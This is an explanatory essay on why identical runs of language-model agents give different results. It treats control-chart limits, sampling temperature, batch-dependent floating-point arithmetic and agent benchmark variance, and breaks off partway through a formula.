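# Run-to-Run Variation in Language-Model Agents and the Width of Control Limits

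## What does it mean to call differences between identical runs common-cause variation?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe tool-using agents as systems that retrieve information, call software tools, retain state, plan sequences of actions and alter their digital or physical environment. An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, though nobody has changed anything in between. To tell whether an agent has got worse, we therefore need to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Factories have had a method for this problem since the 1920s.

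Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a function that misreads European dates, and tests hidden from the agent check whether the repair works. On Monday the agent searches the code, opens the right file and corrects the fault, and the tests pass. On Tuesday the company starts the same agent on an untouched copy of the same code. The agent searches for a different word first, finds another file that also handles dates, edits that one and reports success, but the tests fail. Differences like this between identical runs are common.

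A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt to the graded result. Its trajectory is the full sequence of model text, tool calls and tool results. Here the two trajectories diverged at the first search. The scaffold is the program around the model that builds its prompts, gives it tools and determines when a run ends. A pass or fail is a result of the model together with its scaffold and tools, though people tend to attribute it to the model alone.

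"Identical" here means that the two runs had the same conditions. The company kept the same model version, settings, prompt, scaffold, tools, task, starting files and tests. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) defines a generative agent as a system whose behaviour can change with its context, tools, base model or environment, so these four are a reasonable list of what to hold constant. Context includes memory, which is easy to overlook. An agent that carries Monday's notes into Tuesday is working in a new context. Pan and colleagues add that evidence of reliability holds for the exact configuration tested, so a changed prompt, model, tool or workflow requires new tests of whatever the change affects. Identical runs can still differ for reasons such as the random draws by which the model picks each piece of text, small numerical differences that depend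 on what else the server is processing, and outside services that respond slowly or not at all.

### Common causes and special causes

The physicist Walter Shewhart worked out the theory at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asks the reader to write the letter *a* several times, making each copy identical. The letters differ however hard the writer tries, because the paper is rough, the pencil lead is uneven, and there are other causes that nobody could list. Yet one person's letters stay within a certain range, and a stranger can tell them from someone else's. Shewhart therefore calls a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. By this definition, an agent that fails four runs in ten every month is under control, even though it performs badly.

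Shewhart used the term *chance causes* for the unknown causes of variation, and *assignable causes* for those outside a constant system that an investigator can find and eliminate. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who edited Shewhart's later lectures, called them common and special causes. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) wrote that common causes belong to the system and affect a whole group of workers, while a special cause is specific to a certain worker or machine. He estimated from his own experience that about 85 percent of trouble came from common causes and 15 percent from special causes, but meant these figures only as an indication.

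Deming's version fits agents better because Shewhart's chance causes are unknown by definition, whereas engineers know some of the causes of an agent's variation and introduce one of them, random sampling, on purpose. Sampling is a common cause because it operates in every run, including the successful ones. If the model's provider had replaced the model on Monday night, or an expired password had broken the search tool, that would have been a special cause.

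Calling the difference between the two runs common-cause variation therefore means that Tuesday's failure needs no explanation specific to Tuesday. Most failed trajectories contain a wrong turn somewhere, so the visible one in Tuesday's trajectory doesn't refute this claim, though it can make the claim hard to accept. The claim would be wrong if something absent on Monday caused the wrong turn, and two runs are not enough to tell whether it did.

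The claim can also be false. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, reports that he always found assignable causes in the early stages of any attempt at control, even where people had repeated an operation under "presumably the same essential conditions". He would seldom conclude that a process was in control before at least 25 successive samples of four had passed his test. The order of the results mattered as much as their number. When he took 204 measurements of electrical insulation in the order of manufacture and averaged them in fours, several averages fell outside the limits, and his colleagues went on to find and remove the causes. When he wrote the same 204 numbers on chips, mixed them in a bowl and drew them out again, this evidence of assignable causes disappeared. Keeping only an agent's monthly success rate can hide assignable causes in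 the same way, because it discards the order of the runs within each month.

### The control chart

A control chart plots one result per period, in order, with a centre line at the long-run average and a control limit on either side. The limits are usually three standard deviations from the centre line. The standard deviation measures how far results typically are from their average.

Take an agent that receives 100 new tasks a day, attempts each once and succeeds on 90 percent of them in the long run. If the tasks are independent draws from an unchanging mix, chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Three of those on either side put the limits at 81 and 99 percent. Statisticians call a chart of this kind a P chart, and it rests on the binomial distribution, the one that governs counts of heads in coin tosses, as Chang and Ghafariasl (2025), in *A Review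 of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, note. Ten invented days might look like this:

```
 99%  - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -   upper control limit
 96%                    o
 93%    o                           o
 90%  ------o-------o-----------o--------------   centre line
 87%                        o           o
 84%            o
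 81%  - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -   lower control limit
 78%                                        o
day     1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
```

The agent failed 16 tasks on day 3, compared with an average of 10, and its success rate fell by nine points between days 5 and 6. Neither result is evidence of a change, though both would draw questions in a weekly meeting. Day 10 is below the lower control limit, so someone should investigate it.

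How far a result can vary by chance depends on the number of attempts, and people judge this poorly by eye. Shewhart's 1931 book gives an example from two telephone products. Inspectors found 15 defective units among 498 of one product in May and 3 among 99 of the other in February. Both rates were 3.0 percent, against long-run averages of about 1 percent. Only the May figure fell outside its limits, because a sample of 99 can reach 3 percent by chance far more easily than a sample of 498.

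Shewhart chose three standard deviations on practical grounds, because three "seems to be an acceptable economic value", and no theorem requires that number. He points out that more than eight ninths of results must fall within three standard deviations whatever the shape of their distribution (Chebyshev's inequality). For results that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, he put the false-alarm rate at about three in 1,000. In the example of 100 tasks a day, the exact rate is nearer two in 1,000, or one false alarm in roughly 500 days.

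### What wrong limits cost

Deming lists two mistakes a worker can make with a machine: adjusting it when it is better left alone, and failing to adjust it when it needs adjustment. Moving the control limits makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely.

Suppose the company draws its limits at 87 and 93 percent, one standard deviation from the centre. An unchanged agent's daily rate will then fall outside them on about one day in four. Each time, an engineer reads the failed trajectories, finds a wrong turn and rewrites the prompt to prevent it. The next day's rate will probably be closer to 90 percent, as it would have been without the rewrite, but the engineer will credit the new prompt. Deming compares a worker in this position to someone drawing blindfold handfuls from a mixture of black and white beans. The worker has no control over how many black beans each handful contains,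 and adjusting the work without a statistical signal only makes matters worse.

Deming encountered a motor-freight company that sent its drivers a letter after every mistake, which amounts to setting the control limit at zero. Its 150 drivers had made 617 mistakes in a year, about four each, and Deming put the upper limit at 12. Seven drivers reached it. Most of the others were getting letters about mistakes caused by the system. Even the seven turned out to have unusually difficult routes or very high mileage. A point outside the limits is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause.

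Limits that are too wide make real changes harder to detect. Suppose the agent's true success rate drops from 90 to 80 percent. With the lower limit at 81, each day's result has a 54 percent chance of falling below it, and the company will notice within two days on average. With the limit at 75, the daily chance is about 9 percent and the average wait is eleven days, during which the agent fails twice as many tasks as before. Even well-placed limits are slow to reveal small changes. With the limit at 81, a drop to 85 percent produces a signal on only about one day in nine. Engineers therefore sometimes add rules, such as an alarm after eight consecutive points on one side of the centre line, but each extra rule raises the number of false alarms, as Chang and Ghafariasl warn.

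Limits can also go out of date. Helm and colleagues applied Shewhart's limits to a numerical summary of the behaviour of simulated groups of language-model agents that learned from one another's answers. Limits fixed from an early period set off repeated alarms as the agents took in new information. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps largely stopped the alarms. Fixed limits suit these agents poorly because the agents were designed to change, but the result is also a reminder that calling a system "unchanged" is a substantial assumption.

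### The variation floor

The variation floor is the run-to-run variation that remains while the model, prompt, tools and task stay fixed. Its equivalent in quality control is the variation left after a factory has removed the assignable causes. Deming thought the worker at the machine was right to leave this to chance, but that "management must not leave the remaining variation to chance." Older textbooks had told the factory to do so, which encouraged the idea, also suggested by the word "floor", that this variation can't be reduced.

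One of his cases is a small shoe manufacturer whose sewing-machine operators were losing much of their time rethreading their machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness, but the problem affected all the machines and operators alike, which is the mark of a common cause. A few tests traced it to cheap thread, and switching to better thread fixed it. The operators could not have fixed it themselves because they did not buy the thread, and a control chart would not have signalled the problem because bad thread was part of the shop's normal operation.

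Repairing a broken search tool likewise returns an agent to its usual 90 percent success rate but doesn't make it better than it was before the tool broke. Deming says that removing any special cause returns a process to its usual level without improving the system. Reducing the variation between identical runs requires changing something that every run shares, such as the sampling settings, the scaffold or the provider's servers. Someone who only sends the agent tasks may not have access to some of these. After such a change, the old control limits no longer apply. Less variation isn't always an improvement, because an agent that fails every run also has no run-to-run variation.

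So the floor depends on what stays fixed. Whether some of the variation would remain after every change anyone could make is an empirical question that can't be settled by calling the variation "common cause".

### Fixed panels and live streams

The limits of 81 and 99 percent are for an agent that receives 100 *new* tasks each day. In a live stream like this, new tasks arrive in every period and the agent normally attempts each one once, as a customer-service agent does. A company that wants to check its agent may instead use a fixed panel, a set of tasks that the agent reruns in every monitoring period.

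The daily success rate can look the same on a panel and on a live stream but vary for different reasons. An agent that always solves 90 of the 100 tasks on a panel and never solves the other ten scores 90 percent every day. Its run-to-run variation is zero, so limits of 81 and 99 would be far too wide, and even one day at 89 would be worth investigating. On a live stream where nine tasks in ten are solvable, the same agent's daily rate will vary between roughly 81 and 99 percent, because some days bring more of the tasks it can't solve than others. If an agent instead has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, the limits are 81 and 99 on both the panel and the stream, and all of the variation comes from the runs.

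## Why does the same request produce different text, even at temperature 0?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two identical requests can produce different text because the software is usually set to pick at random. The scores also change slightly between requests, so the text can differ even with random picking switched off.

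### Random sampling

Suppose the agent that is repairing the date function is about to search the code, and only three words are plausible as its search term: *date*, *parse* and *format*, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The software converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [ exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... ]
```

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets a larger share of the probability.

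| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *date* | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| *parse* | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| *format* | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software just takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding).

At temperatures above 0, the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the word. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.665 gives *date*, a draw between 0.665 and 0.910 gives *parse*, and a higher draw gives *format*. The probability that two independent runs pick the same word is the sum of the squares of the words' probabilities, which is 51 percent at temperature 1 and 77 percent at temperature 0.5.

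At most steps, the next token is more predictable than in this example. In the middle of a common phrase, the leading token may have a probability of 99 percent, so two runs will choose the same token about 98 percent of the time. But if two runs agree on each token with probability 0.98, they agree on all of the first 100 tokens with probability 0.98^100, or 13 percent, and on all of the first 1,000 with probability less than 2 in a billion. Once they disagree on a token, they are continuing different texts, so the model's scores for later tokens differ too.

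Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9, *date* and *parse* stay because their probabilities add up to 0.910, and *format* drops out. The software then rescales the remaining two probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collect the reasons for building randomness into language models. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, and on mathematical problems a model often does better if it samples several lines of reasoning and takes a vote on the answer. They separate this intended randomness from unintended randomness caused by hardware and software.

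Computers generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed, so reusing the seed should reproduce the draws. But LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that the usual sampling function gives different draws depending on which requests the inference engine handles together. The developers of SGLang, an open-source inference engine, replaced it with a function that derives the randomness for each request from that request's own seed. Even then, the seed fixes only the draws, and the probabilities can still change. If the boundary between *date* and *parse* shifts from 0.665 to 0.667, a draw of 0.666 gives a different word.

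### What providers let users set

Users of several leading hosted models can no longer choose temperature 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request whose reasoning setting is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two never accept a temperature.

Anthropic has also restricted the sampling settings that users can change. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for that model on Amazon's cloud service, temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be 0.99 or unset. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, reports that Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists all three as ignored.

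When OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023, it promised only a "best effort" at repeatability. It also provided a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the server configuration, and said that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even then. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed parameter and that it is deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI requires the Responses interface for tool calls with Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. If the report is still accurate, developers can't set a seed for agents that use tools with these models.

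For such an agent, sampling is a common cause of variation that only the provider can change. Temperature 0 is still available for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most experiments on variation at temperature 0 use them.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

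Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different answers.

A token's score is the result of very many such sums. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that has only 7 bits for the significant digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a score of 10.02 becomes 10.00 and a score of 10.04 becomes 10.0625. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how the gap between the two highest scores changed when Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, processed a text alongside others instead of alone. The smallest change in BF16 was exactly 0.0625. It was 0.0078 in FP16, which has 10 bits for the digits, and about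 one millionth in FP32, which has 23.

A change of 0.0625 in a token's score can alter what greedy decoding picks only when the top two tokens are nearly level. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example. In one run the model gave *know* a probability of 49.75 percent and *have* 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, *have* was at 46.65 percent and *know* at 46.64 percent. The gap between the two scores was about 0.125, or two steps of 0.0625, in the first run and almost zero in the second, and the answers continued with different words.

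Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked whether the top token changes only when the top two scores are nearly tied. In one FP16 test of 32,640 steps, it changed 62 times, each time at a step where the scores were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3 percent of the steps were that close.

Numerical differences matter little when the software samples without a fixed seed. A difference of 0.0625 turns an even choice between two tokens into 51.6 against 48.4 percent, but two independent draws would have disagreed about half the time anyway. Numerical differences therefore explain variation at temperature 0 or with a fixed seed, but add almost nothing to the variation that unseeded sampling at temperature 1 already produces.

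### How other people's requests change the order

Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation for why the order of addition changes when the request has not. According to that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of operations in parallel and adds each result to the total as it comes in, so the order depends on which thread finishes first. Yuan and colleagues describe the problem this way, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their description when disputing it.

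Its counter-example is to multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results match to the last bit every time, although the GPU works in parallel and rounds throughout. Finishing order matters only when a program uses *atomic adds*, in which threads add to a shared total as they finish. Programmers mostly avoid these in language-model software by giving an entire sum to one processor core, or by splitting it into fixed parts and combining the parts in a fixed order. The calculation that produces text typically contains no atomic adds, though some calculations used in training do. Joshi and colleagues still list them as a possible source of variation, since some libraries use them for speed, but atomic adds aren't needed to explain the variation users see.

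The better explanation is that the order of addition depends on the batch size. A GPU is more efficient when it processes many requests together, so the server groups whatever requests it has at that moment. A large batch provides enough work for every core to compute complete sums. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, spreads them over several cores and adds the partial results at the end. This is faster but changes the order of addition. For very small batches, the software may also switch to another hardware instruction with its own internal order of addition.

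A *kernel* is the program that carries out one such operation on the GPU. Standard kernels are not *batch-invariant*, meaning that the numerical result for a request can change depending on what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and got different values for the same row. Each calculation gives the same result every time it is repeated, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the user can't control. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

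The order of addition can also change with how the engine handles a single request, unless the kernels prevent it. The engine may process a long prompt in one piece or in several, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text.

Load also selects one of a few fixed ways of doing the arithmetic, so its effect is less like random noise than one might expect, and most of the time the model still chooses the same token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics with batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which one prompt went through the model Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the output from the batch of 8 differed, starting at token 58. One prompt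 can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a larger batch need not cause a larger difference.

### One thousand completions

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8 percent chance of being identical.

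All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end partway through a sentence saying that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. From token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, and a reader might not notice the difference. The 992 answers then split repeatedly at later tokens where the leading candidates were almost equally likely.

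When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is stronger evidence than the matrix example because it shows that removing the dependence on the batch was enough to remove the variation. LMSYS got a similar result with different software. In 50 trials that mixed prompts of different lengths in random batches, Qwen3-8B produced up to 18 different outputs in SGLang's normal mode and one in its batch-invariant mode.

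Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a few of its many expert sub-networks. It selects the experts by score, so in principle a near-tie between two experts could also flip and change the calculation much more than a rounding error would. In the Feynman test, any variation from expert selection disappeared along with the batch dependence, but the test doesn't show how often such flips happened. At its announcement, LMSYS's deterministic mode covered only dense models, which use the whole network for every token.

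### How large the differences are

Yuan and colleagues ran the broadest set of comparisons. They took four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models that write long chains of thought, and gave them five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model worked through each set under 12 configurations: two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. With greedy decoding, all 12 scores should have been equal. The standard deviations, in percentage points, were as follows for two of the sets, AIME 2024 with 30 competition problems and MATH500 with 500:

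| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first figure, 9.15 points, is surprisingly large, since the standard deviation of the score would be 9.1 points if a coin toss decided each of the 30 answers. However, it is only a rough estimate, because it comes from twelve configurations and each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The contrast between the formats is much more reliable. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of the first model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

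The two reasoning models varied more than the other two in every BF16 column. Their answers are much longer, so there are more chances for a flip, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. Answer length also varied across configurations, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, averaged over problems, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME.

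The experimenters changed the hardware between runs, so these results don't quite measure the variation floor. A company with one server and one type of GPU would see only the variation from batching. A customer of a large provider might see more, if the provider spreads requests over several kinds of machine.

Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling at temperature 0.7. They averaged each model's score over 16 runs of AIME in each of six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation of a model's six averages ranged from 0.6 to 1.7 points. They attribute most of this variation to numerical precision, but I doubt the experiment can support that conclusion.

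If p(1−p) averaged 0.1 across the problems, where p is the chance of solving a given problem, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. The measured values are about that size. With 64 runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), which is hard to explain if precision is the main cause.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) later measured the effect of batching by itself. It compared requests in batches of different sizes with a reference run and counted a changed token only where the two texts had been identical up to that point. Across five open-weight models and three sets of problems, the token changed at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps. The chance of a difference accumulates with length, as it does with sampling. If each token had an independent 0.3 percent chance of changing, two runs would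 agree on the first 100 tokens 74 percent of the time and on the first 1,000 tokens 5 percent of the time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a similar rate in BF16, with 320 flips in 32,640 steps. On the same GPU, they found 45 flips in FP16 and none in FP32. They also found that the rate can depend on details users are unlikely to check. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54 percent of steps, while batches of 32 never changed it. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect, so someone who tested only at that length would conclude that the model was deterministic.

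*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) reports the measurement closest to an ordinary rerun. A model with 4 billion parameters answered 3,380 questions at temperature 0 on a single GPU. Restarting the software and sending the same questions in the same order changed 24.56 percent of the texts, and sending them in a different order changed 29.00 percent. Only 1.38 percent of the grades changed with the same order and 1.72 percent with a different one. With batch-invariant kernels, neither a restart nor a new order changed any tokens.

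The effect of a restart alone is surprising, since the server received the same requests in the same order. The engine continually regroups requests as some finish and others start, and it sometimes interrupts one to free memory, so small differences in timing probably led to different batches. If so, timing affects the output through the grouping of requests, not through the order in which threads finish an addition. Rane's results also support the near-tie explanation. When he switched on features that should not change the output, 70 percent of the changed grades came from the tenth of the questions on which the model's choices had been closest.

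### Is server load a common cause?

Server load is a common cause of variation in Deming's sense, like the cheap thread in his shoe factory example. Every request arrives at a server that is handling some number of other requests, and successful runs are as exposed to this as failed ones. Load is a known cause, and a provider can measure it and remove its effect, but that does not make it an assignable cause.

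Load is effectively random to users, who normally can't find out how many requests shared a batch with theirs and so can't sort their runs by load or correct for it. Joshi and colleagues point out that whether a server is deterministic depends on what we count as its input. The server may be deterministic if the input is the whole batch, but it isn't if the input is one user's prompt. A company that draws a control chart for its agent treats the prompt as the input, because it knows only its own requests.

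This classification assumes that load changes individual results without moving the average. If a model did worse on a crowded server, failures would cluster in busy hours, and a company that plotted its results by time of day could find the pattern and would have good reason to look for an assignable cause. Rane's experiment gives the assumption some support. Limiting the engine to 16 simultaneous requests instead of 128 changed 28.5 percent of the texts, but accuracy fell by only 0.23 points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 0.52 to a rise of 0.06. The experiment used one small model on one GPU, so the result may not hold for a long agent run on a commercial service.

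A change to the server itself is a special cause, even if the provider doesn't tell users. For example, a provider might start storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits to save memory. When Rane made this change, 3.36 percent of the grades flipped, about twice as many as after a reordering. Yet accuracy rose by only 0.13 points, because nearly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A chart of the overall success rate would be unlikely to show the change. OpenAI designed its system fingerprint to change when the company alters the numerical configuration of its servers, which it said might happen a few times a year. Users could therefore use the fingerprint to distinguish a system change from the ordinary effects of load.

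Load is a common cause for the provider too, but the provider can remove its effect by using batch-invariant kernels, though these run somewhat slower. Batch dependence comes from how engineers wrote the software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same operations through Apple's Metal software, at the sizes and precisions that had caused flips on Nvidia's, and the results were identical to the last bit. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server can do the same as the provider or, more simply, process one request at a time. As a control, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text alone twice, and the top token never changed.

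## How does a different token become a different task outcome?

Most changes in a model's wording do not affect the grade, as Rane's restart test showed. An agent's wording has larger consequences because some of it is commands. The scaffold runs these commands and adds the results to the text the model continues from.

### The feedback loop

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, divide an agent's run into steps. At step k the model receives a context C_k, which contains everything so far, and writes a response G_k, which may include reasoning and tool calls. The tools return a reply R_k. If the scaffold keeps everything, the next context is the old one with both additions at the end:

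```
C_(k+1) = C_k + G_k + R_k
```

The agent repairing the date function might search for *date* in one run and *parse* in another. The first search might return thirty files and the second only five, so one different word in G_1 puts hundreds of different words into C_2. The model then probably opens a different file, whose contents go into C_3. Its edits also persist on disk, so if it edits the wrong file, it will later read and test code that it has altered.

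A small difference matters more to an agent than to a chatbot because it can lead the agent to open a different file and continue from different information. The answers about Richard Feynman that split at "Queens, New York" and "New York City" still continued from almost the same information.

The loop can also undo a difference. An agent that opens the wrong file may find nothing to fix and search again, and one that runs the tests may discover that its repair failed. Two trajectories that share almost no text can therefore both succeed.

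### A split at token 94

Bjarnason and colleagues trace one split. The task was to add a method to the `Paginator` class in Django, a widely used web framework. The class divides long lists into pages. Two runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

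The first run guessed the file's path and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the run inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and it failed. The second run searched the whole directory, studied the code's structure more carefully, put the method in the right place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the split at token 94. It is easy to believe that the different wording led to the different search command, but less certain that the search command led to the misplaced method, because both runs found the right file and the model might have misplaced the method after either search. To find out, someone would have to restart many runs from each version of token 94 and compare their success rates. If the rates were equal, the split would have made the two runs diverge without making either more likely to succeed.

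### Sixty thousand runs

The Django pair comes from a much larger experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub with automated tests that check the solutions. Bjarnason and colleagues used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for use in programming agents) and Devstral-2, which has 123 billion parameters. They ran each model in their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, and in the more elaborate R2E-Gym, both at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend.

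That makes twelve configurations. Each went through all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 calls per run. In what follows, a round is one attempt at each of the 500 tasks. The table gives the average score over ten rounds and the standard deviation between rounds, both in percentage points:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
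|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between a configuration's best and worst rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6 scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. The two measures are consistent, since ten results from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations. More rounds would tend to widen the range but not the standard deviation.

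Many developers run a benchmark once and publish the score. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from round to round, the difference between two rounds of that agent has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A new agent that beats an old one by 2 or 3 points in one round each may therefore be no better.

Deliberate changes to the scaffold or temperature had much larger effects. With the same weights and tasks, Devstral-2 scored 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other when the temperature was set to 0. Bjarnason and colleagues take this drop as evidence that random exploration helps the model solve problems.

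They also give a figure of 24.9 points, which they describe in the introduction as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, and in the results as the largest gain from allowing five attempts at each task instead of one. Only the second description can be right, because the best-to-worst gap for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym is 37 points.

#### Where the trajectories split

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and recorded the position of the first token that differed after the shared prompt. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Switching off random sampling delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens, in trajectories thousands of tokens long.

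If every token had the same chance of differing, a median of 56 would imply a chance of 1.2 percent per token. This is near the top of the 0.3 to 1.3 percent range that *MarginGate* found for batching alone, so numerical differences could explain most of these splits. Tools are a less likely cause because both models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the Django case the runs split before either called a tool.

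#### What the experiment leaves open

All three models have open weights, and the best configuration solved 64 percent of the tasks. A stronger model that nearly always succeeds has less room to vary. OpenAI has also found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. Such a test can make an agent look consistent if it rejects everything the agent writes, or erratic if it accepts only one of two equally good repairs. The results don't show which effect is larger.

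Neither scaffold shortened the context. Many commercial agents use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Bjarnason and colleagues left its effect to future work. A summary might remove trivial differences between two runs, or it might omit an important fact in one run and keep it in the other.

### Why temperature 0 did not narrow the spread

In the table, the standard deviation is higher at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairs and equal in the other two. Pooled over all six, it is about 1.5 points at temperature 0 and 1.2 at the recommended temperatures. With only ten rounds, that difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that greedy decoding *increases* the variation. But if sampling caused most of the variation, the standard deviation should have been far lower at temperature 0.

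A likely explanation is that the outcome depends on whether two trajectories separate, and hardly at all on what separated them. Suppose an agent succeeds on a certain task in 40 percent of runs. Two unrelated runs will then have different results with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 percent. If some pairs of runs stay together to the end, the probability is lower:

```
P(different results) = s × 2p(1 − p)
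```

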